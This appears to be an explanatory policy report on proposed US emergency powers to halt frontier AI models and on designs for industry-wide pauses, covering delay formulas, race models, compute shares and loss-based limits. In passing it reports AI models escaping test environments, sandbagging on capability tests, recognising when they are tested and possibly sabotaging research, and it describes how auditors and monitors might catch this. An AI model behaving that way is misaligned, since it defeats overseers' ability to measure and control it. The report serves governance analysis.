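The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This wording suggests that orders would apply to particular models, as in the FRONTIER Act.

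CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would have a separate power to limit growth. It could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No other bill comes as close to authorizing an industry-wide pause. CAISI could set a strict limit for every developer at once without claiming that any of them was at fault, but it would first need a way to measure growth.

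The secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Until then, the government could halt one dangerous model but might have no power under the act to slow the rest of the field.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the federal and California proposals of November for assuming that someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it. The criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Under the July text, the commerce secretary must apply any published methods for judging the risk before making a finding, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish any.

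### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, the only developer whose models have been halted, drafted its own bill and circulated it to lawmakers. Politico published the draft on October 16. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to halt a model.

Anthropic's draft bill requires about the same amount of harm as the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) puts the threshold at an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) lists the qualifying dangers as biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. If that summary is complete, the draft omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the FRONTIER Act, as well as crimes such as extortion.

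The court procedure narrows the power further. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

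Given what happened in June, Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. A court would have asked Lutnick for the evidence that his letter left out. Judges can issue urgent orders within hours, so going to court doesn't have to be slow. The one-sided list of harms is much harder to defend, because the power is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, something the July FRONTIER Act would not do. Calvin thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim, however, approves of its rules on company security and its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research.

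After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Until recently, overriding state laws had seemed a normal part of a federal bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state laws. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws.

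### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who orders | What triggers it | What stops | Who is bound | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Training, internal use or release | One developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly helping them | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has already happened | Operation of a model or access to it, but not training | One company above the computing and revenue thresholds | No time limit |
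| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | Lack of approval | Release | Every developer of an advanced model | Until approval |
| SAFE AI draft: emergency order | Commerce secretary | Serious and immediate danger | A dangerous model | The developer of that model | Available almost at once |
| SAFE AI draft: growth limits | CAISI | No emergency needed | Growth beyond a set rate | Potentially every frontier developer | Probably 18 months after the bill becomes law |
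| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Release or use | The developer of that model | Once the court agrees |

### A worked example

Suppose testers find that an unreleased model at company A can break into the control systems of power stations and shut the stations down without human help. Companies B and C have models of about the same size. Officials suspect these models can do the same, but nobody has tested them for it.

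Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could immediately serve company A with a provisional order stopping both training and internal use. Company A would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide the outcome. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, and the secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed on day 45. The final order could keep the model switched off until day 135 without renewal.

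Companies B and C would be harder to halt. The secretary could serve provisional orders on them too, since these need only a preliminary determination. But if the companies asked for hearings, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence about each company's own models, and a resemblance to company A's might not be enough. Once the orders lapsed, the secretary could not issue new provisional orders without materially different facts. A careful official might therefore wait for test results while both companies kept working.

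B and C might not know what to test for. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with sensitive details removed, but would not have to publish provisional ones. During the first 45 days, the law would neither require the secretary to warn B and C nor prevent a private warning.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could not yet act, even against company A, because the testers found the capability in a structured test and no covered incident has taken place. If company A's model later escaped and damaged a power station, the secretary could order the company to shut the model down. Company A could still train a replacement, and B and C could keep running their models until they had covered incidents of their own.

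## How much does halting one developer slow AI progress?

Halting one leading American developer in late 2026 would probably slow AI progress by about a month, however long the halt lasted, because another top American company would soon reach the same point. Halting all of the top American companies would slow progress for longer, perhaps as much as a year, until Chinese developers caught up. An order against one company can still be worthwhile, because some dangers come from a single model and end when its developer switches it off.

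### Faulty models and dangerous capabilities

The OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was a danger of this kind. Once OpenAI shut it down, nobody had to stop Google or Anthropic as well. A single-developer order can force such a shutdown when a company won't do it voluntarily.

Other dangers arise from any model that reaches a certain level of capability, whoever built it. Once models can find and exploit software flaws better than most experts, criminals can use them to attack networks. Halting the first developer to reach that level removes one such model, but rivals are working toward the same level and will soon have their own.

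It can be hard to tell whether an incident stems from a problem at one developer or from the capabilities of AI models generally. Since the July break-in, which looked like a failure at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have reported similar but less serious incidents, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. If several companies' models can break out of their test environments, the cause is at least partly how capable the models have become, and fixing OpenAI's prototype does little about that.

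When an AI developer stops short of a valuable capability, its rivals want that capability as much as before, and they now have a chance to get there first. Closing a bank is simpler. When California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, no other bank had a reason to take up its bets on long-term bonds. If anything, its failure made other banks more careful.

### The delay formula

The frontier is the capability of the best model anywhere. Let the leader's lead, *L*, be the number of months its nearest rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose the government halts the leader for *D* months and the rival keeps its pace.

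Nobody moves beyond the leader's current level until the leader restarts, after *D* months, or the rival arrives, after *L* months. The earlier of these events ends the standstill. From then on the frontier advances at its old speed, but it reaches every later level behind schedule, by

delay = the smaller of *D* and *L*.

If a developer with a three-month lead is halted for six months, its rival catches up in month three and keeps going. The original leader restarts in month six, three months behind. A capability that it would have reached in month 10 arrives in month 13, when the rival reaches it. A two-year halt would still delay the field by only three months, and the rest of the delay would affect only the halted company.

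Halting a trailing developer delays the frontier by nothing, because another company was setting it.

If the government halts several developers, *L* becomes the leading developer's lead over the most advanced one still free to work. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B and five months ahead of C. Halting only A delays AI progress by one month and halting only B doesn't delay it, but a long halt on both delays it by five months.

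The formula applies only to orders that stop training and internal research. The June order left Anthropic free to train new models, so it probably did little to slow research on the next model.

### How far apart the developers are

American developers are only a short time apart. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a comparable model, 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The lead kept changing in the autumn. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes OpenAI and Anthropic releasing new flagship models in September, followed in October by Google, which many people thought could no longer compete. These dates suggest that the leader is about a month ahead of the second company and one or two months ahead of the third. Release dates are only a rough guide, though, because every company has unreleased models.

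Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives a range of four to eight months.

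Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, made the gap look smaller. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstates the result, because even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

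In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then about a month old, on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On a second index, K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). By early December, however, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the first index, compared with three points at its launch, so the American companies seem to have pulled away again.

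Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers lag, since developers can prepare for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that models with downloadable weights trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones.

The gap also depends on the skill measured. In a joint British and American test of hacking ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI warned that Kimi K3's result was unusually uncertain because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. K3.1 Pro is also much better at software-security work, according to Franzen, so this gap has probably narrowed. An official who wants to halt a model because of its hacking ability should measure the lead in hacking,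 which could differ by months from the lead on a general index.

The table applies the formula to these estimates, using four to eight months for China.

| Target of the halt | Lead over the nearest developer still free | Delay from a 3-month halt | Delay from a 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trailing US developer | None | None | None |
| The leading US developer | About 1 month | About 1 month | About 1 month |
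| The top two US developers | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months |
| All US developers | 4 to 8 months | 3 months | 4 to 8 months |

Extending the halt from three months to a year adds no further delay unless the halt covers every American developer. Adding the second company to the order helps very little while Google is so close behind.

### When rivals learn from the leader

The formula treats the rival's pace as fixed, but a rival that has been copying the leader may slow when the leader stops. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although the lead is only four to eight months. It reasons that Chinese developers get much of their progress from American algorithms and from distilling American models.

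Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out the mathematics. Each month the follower advances by a fixed amount *a* through its own research, and by learning from the leader it also closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. While both are moving, the lead is *G*/(*a* + *δG*) months. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy each month, and it catches up after

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

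Suppose the follower is 30 points behind the leader and gains five points a month, one through its own research and four by learning from the leader. The leader is then six months ahead. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap shrinks. The follower closes about 21 points in the first six months, but the last nine points take another six months, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

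Gan took both the lead and the one-year catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and solved for the amount of learning those two numbers imply, so these calculations do not confirm that group's estimate. With a six-month lead, Chinese developers would have to get about 80% of their progress from the American frontier. The figure is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with about a tenth of the computing power, which is hard to explain without some distillation of American models. The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. After American companies strengthened their defenses against it, Chinese developers went more than two months without a major flagship release, which critics took as proof of copying. The Decoder's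 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain Kimi K3's poor hacking score. American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave less for a rival to copy.

But Moonshot released K3.1 Pro while those defenses were in place. The company credits Kimi K3's gains to its own technical work, including new methods for training the model and handling long texts. 佘 considers K3.1 Pro the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot could have collected American answers before the defenses went up, and it has an interest in denying that it copied. Still, a company that got four-fifths of its progress from American models should have struggled for longer than Moonshot did. The one-year estimate is possible but probably toward the upper end of the plausible range.

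The extra months also depend on every leading developer stopping. If the government halted only Anthropic, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

A follower that overtakes a halted leader can no longer advance by copying it. In Gan's main scenario, the Chinese program working alone would advance at 13% of the American pace. If it depends that heavily on American work, a long American halt would slow the whole field for much more than a year, even though China would take the lead after 12 months.

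The scenario includes a 36-month American halt that begins when AI can do all of the engineering work in machine learning. Chinese developers overtake the Americans during the halt, but the Americans are still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They do so in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a delay of about 22 months. The delay is shorter than the halt because the American companies' stock of chips keeps growing while they are stopped. After restarting, they make progress in less than four months that would otherwise have taken 18, which leaves very little time to notice that something is going wrong.

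### Where the staff and computing power go

A halted company's resources could still be used, either by the company itself or by its competitors. Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, according to an estimate cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Many of these agreements run for years. During a short halt, Anthropic would presumably keep the chips and use them to serve customers with its existing models. A long halt could force it to give up some of the chips, and its competitors would be the most likely to take them.

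In Gan's model, a developer needs four times the computing power to double its pace. If a rival took over all the chips of a halted developer its own size, it would have twice the computing power and work about 41% faster. A rival that started one month behind would reach the point where the halted developer stopped in about three weeks. After roughly two and a half months, the frontier would be back on its original schedule and would then move ahead of it, so the halt would have sped up the field. No rival could take over that many chips overnight, but even a partial transfer would shorten the delay.

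Rented chips can also help developers abroad. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. If American companies stopped renting such chips, more might be available to Chinese customers, which could undo most of the benefit of a national halt. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader.

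Researchers at a halted company may leave too and take what they know with them. California, where most leading developers are headquartered, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Even the FRONTIER Act's rule on derived models would not cover methods that a former employee remembers. The June order didn't last long enough to show how many researchers would leave.

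A rival could also steal the model. The Institute for Progress thinks that well-resourced governments can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. A successful theft would erase the lead at once. A halt might make theft less likely, because a company that isn't racing to train its next model can put more effort into security. The AI Futures Project argues that a halt could even leave the United States further ahead, since in a fast but insecure race China might steal the most powerful models soon after American companies built them.

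### How a halt changes the race

Besides delaying progress, removing a competitor can change how carefully the others work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so cutting precautions helps a team win. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

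A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. To match it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up does better by cutting safety only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as *Δ*/*e* without being challenged, so a larger lead lets it be more careful.

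The effect of removing a team therefore depends on which team it is. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and *e* is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Removing the runner-up widens the gap to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. Removing the weakest team leaves it at 70%. Removing the leader leaves two teams 0.1 apart and raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

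Removing the leader looks especially bad with those numbers. If the three capabilities are instead random numbers between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 75%. It stays at 75% if either the leader or the last team drops out, and falls to 50% if the runner-up does. Armstrong and colleagues found that having fewer teams usually makes the race safer, but in this version all the benefit comes from removing the runner-up. Emergency orders will mostly apply to leaders, because leaders reach dangerous capabilities first.

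A temporary halt may be worse than a permanent one, because the leader stays in the race and loses its lead. If the halt lasts exactly as long as the lead, the top two teams end up level, and in this model neither takes any precautions.

The result also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, removing any one of three teams lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%. Real developers have partial knowledge, since they publish test scores but keep some models secret. The model leaves out regulators, customers and everything that happens after the first success, so it is better at showing the direction of an effect than its size.

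Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the size of this effect by modeling three equal companies that decide how much of their computing power to use for research. Arriving early improves a company's chance of a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share. When the companies race at full speed, each uses 50% of its computing power for research, and Gan assumes that the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

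If one company almost stops, the other two cut their research only to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. Most of that drop comes from removing the stopped company's own share of the danger, which by the paper's formula would alone lower the risk to about 61%. The others' slower pace accounts for only about four points. If all three companies had to slow down as much as the first, the risk would fall to 6%. These probabilities are illustrative, but they suggest that halting one company does little to slow its rivals.

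*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to whether their opponent had just played safe. Unlike these players, companies have to consider lawyers, customers and regulators, but a developer that returns from a halt in second place would still be strongly tempted to cut corners.

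### How much a year is worth

The Institute for Progress is cautious about slowing American companies. It argues that restricting their closed models reduces risk only temporarily, because Chinese and open-weight models follow about eight months later. In August 2026 it expected Chinese organizations to be widely using a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which would leave the United States about four months to strengthen its defenses. The institute also estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, so defenders who catch up with one generation of models soon face a more capable one.

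It favors lengthening the American lead first. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the American advantage in computing power from about 10 times to well over 100 times. Combined with action against distillation and other measures, this could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Many advocates of a slowdown should want this too, because the lead limits how long an American halt can delay AI progress.

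The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing only American companies would buy "at most a year or so", but thinks a well-used year would substantially reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI. It would start strict limits no later than when AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether strict limits would do good today. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it, and China might also choose to slow down for its own safety.

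Opponents consider any such plan reckless. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* compares it to unilateral disarmament and notes that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight AI system to attack Taiwanese government websites. That is a good argument against relying on a halt to prevent hacking with models people have already downloaded, but a weaker one against a halt meant to keep control of more powerful models that nobody has built yet.

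The think tank and the forecasters give similar figures for the lead but disagree more about whether the government could use the extra time well. One of the institute's conditions for any new policy is that it should not systematically disadvantage careful companies and countries. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the institute's analysis, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that rules for American companies alone could do this. A series of orders against whichever American company was ahead would also fail this condition if the company had gained its lead while acting carefully.

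Halting one developer gains about a month, which is enough for some kinds of work. In June, Anthropic added a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report within 18 days, and a month would let software companies fix many of the flaws that a new model had found. But a month is far too short for the research that the AI Futures Project hopes to fit into a year.

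## How would an industry-wide pause work, and what would trigger it?

An industry-wide pause could limit what AI developers do with their computing power, which models they use in research, how capable their models become, or how much risk they run. It could start when models reach a set level of capability, or when one company's model fails a safety test. Researchers and companies have published designs for all of these limits and triggers, but no government has yet imposed such a pause on the frontier developers.

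### What the employees asked for

In July, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development across the whole field. They did not ask anyone to stop development. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and the employees feared that AI could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

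The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures in early August. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi.

The statement does not specify what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who should run it, so people with different aims could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared that AI's ability to create better AI would take off like a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and wanted to slow the race toward that point. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

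### All computing power for customers

A week later the AI Futures Project published four ways to slow American developers. The simplest would require them to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave idle any chips they could not use for that. Developers could not train better models, but they would keep earning money from the ones they already had. The group thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap while officials set up something better.

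An auditor would check that the work a company logged as customer requests really came from customers. The auditor would need roughly the same access as a trusted employee, though the group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

The most obvious way to cheat would be for a cooperative customer to use a developer's models to generate training data, or to work through practice problems and grade the answers, and then send the results back to the developer. The group would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on anything their customers' requests produce.

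Even a company that kept to these rules could prepare for the end of the pause. It could stockpile training data beforehand if it expected the pause, and its engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Frontier training would stop completely, but the company might be in a better position when it resumed training than when it stopped.

### Fixed shares for customers and safety research

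A longer-lasting version sets minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. In the group's example, each company must use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. It can use the remaining 5% as it likes, including for work on more capable models.

The duty to publish exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Most projects mix the two, and the company knows far more about them than any official does. A company that has to publish its code and results gains little by labelling capability research as safety research, because it would pay for all the work and share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor can then check whether the company published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

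However, a company that expects its code to become public may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would then study systems that nobody uses any more. As a compromise, the group proposes starting with a 5% safety share, which is low enough to do little harm if companies spend all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture, but auditors would see the full records. The share would rise toward 25% as the arrangement was shown to work.

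Officials would also measure how capable the models were becoming, as they would under the SAFE AI draft's growth limits, and tighten the shares if progress was too fast. Companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. To detect this, auditors could train a copy of the model on the tested tasks to reveal any hidden ability, and use AI systems to search the company's research for signs that it had taught the model to fail.

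The group ran its forecasting model with these shares taking effect once AI can fully automate coding. It assumed that the published safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the companies would in effect have 10% for progress. In Gan's model, a developer needs four times the computing power to double its pace. By that rough measure, a company that had been using half its computing power for research would slow to about 45% of its old speed.

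In the projection, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have it later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could do more of the safety work.

### Only older models in AI research

The group's next design does better on this. It would let companies train any model, but they could use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary version of this rule has a 14-day wait.

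In the group's projections, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than fixed shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. That makes sense, because a ban on new AI research assistants slows progress only a little while humans do most of the research, but a great deal once AI does it. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development therefore have less reason to object to the rule, since they should expect it to have little effect. The public would also usually have been using a model for months before it helped design its successor. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage that design work.

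Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which is harder than counting chips. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and the same programming session might improve a billing system or a training run. A company could describe research as routine engineering, or as testing, monitoring or safety work if those were exempt. The group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

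### A cap on assessed risk

Computing power and model age are stand-ins for the group's main concern, the chance of a catastrophe. The group would prefer to limit that chance directly, if officials could make this work. Several outside assessors would each estimate the risk a company's operations would create over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a cap, such as 1% a month.

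The 1% comes from an illustration. Suppose that going from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take control from humans. Suppose also that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total would be

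1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%,

which is close to the target. The group admits that this is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

Unlike the other designs, a risk cap would reward companies for making safer choices, and it would slow development when the danger was greatest. A company could continue at full speed if it switched to a safer kind of model, even one that needed ten times the computing power. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor would have to withdraw that model, not just work more slowly.

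Assessors would need to see almost everything, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was fairly concerned that the information would help other developers, and a government could address that concern by reading the unredacted version. A harder problem is that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

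A legal limit on risk of 1% a month is the furthest of the four designs from being usable. Assessors would have to estimate risk with a precision that nobody has achieved, and an existing METR assessment that the AI Futures Project cites gives no numerical estimate. The limit would also give a hostile government more room to punish a disfavored company than a uniform rule on computing power would.

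Some of the groundwork for auditors already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI does, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are close to the quantities an auditor would have to check under the fixed shares and the nine-month rule. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about the same access as its internal risk teams. The AI Futures Project wants the government to start with a trial, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%, so it does not have to invent the procedures during an emergency.

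### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how capable their models may become. It suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next token, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

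loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Companies measure it after pretraining, before the later stages that turn the model into an assistant.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss scores even though they would show competitors where the company stood (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.70 to 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He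 also expects current methods of checking models to work less well in that range, partly because models will more often recognize that they are being tested.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

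On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This was a considerable change from *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued that preventing superintelligence would be risky and would take something like global surveillance.

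Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

They may not have long to decide. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years. At the new one it takes less than five months. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.)

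### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for good results. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists GPT-4.5 with a loss of about 0.876 and an index score of 137, and o3 with a higher loss, about 0.902, but also a higher score, 149. A rule that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

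History supports Kaplan here. thezvi (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Kaplan also objected that a company can shift its score by changing how it organizes training or formats the test. He warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable.

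Different companies' scores can't be compared directly either, because each company tests on its own code. Outsiders can compare only how fast the scores fall. Davidmanheim adds that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss is 0.76 per token. If the other divides it into 130, its model's loss is 0.58 per token, which falls below a limit of 0.70 even though the model is no better. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first.

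Companies could easily fix part of this by measuring loss per character on a text that an outside body keeps secret from all of them. But loss also fails to capture reinforcement learning, and no such fix exists for that. This defect is more serious because a company facing a cap would shift its effort to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would help check these measures, a provision that neither OpenAI essay includes. A set of measures is harder to game than a single number, but it is also harder to turn into a trigger, because someone has to decide what happens when only one measure crosses its threshold.

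### When one company's failed test stops the rest

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a more concrete trigger. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The pause would last until investigators had worked out what happened and the developers had put safeguards in place.

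The test for restarting would probably be stricter than the test for stopping, because with a single threshold, a model near it could be stopped and restarted repeatedly.

In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Schuett contrasted his proposed pause with the open letter earlier that year that called for a six-month pause on AI development. His pause would happen only if a test found something dangerous, would last as long as the problem did, and could happen many times.

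The proposal has four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make developers comply.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outside testers | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through agreed penalties | The developers together |
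| One auditor for everyone | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required by law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

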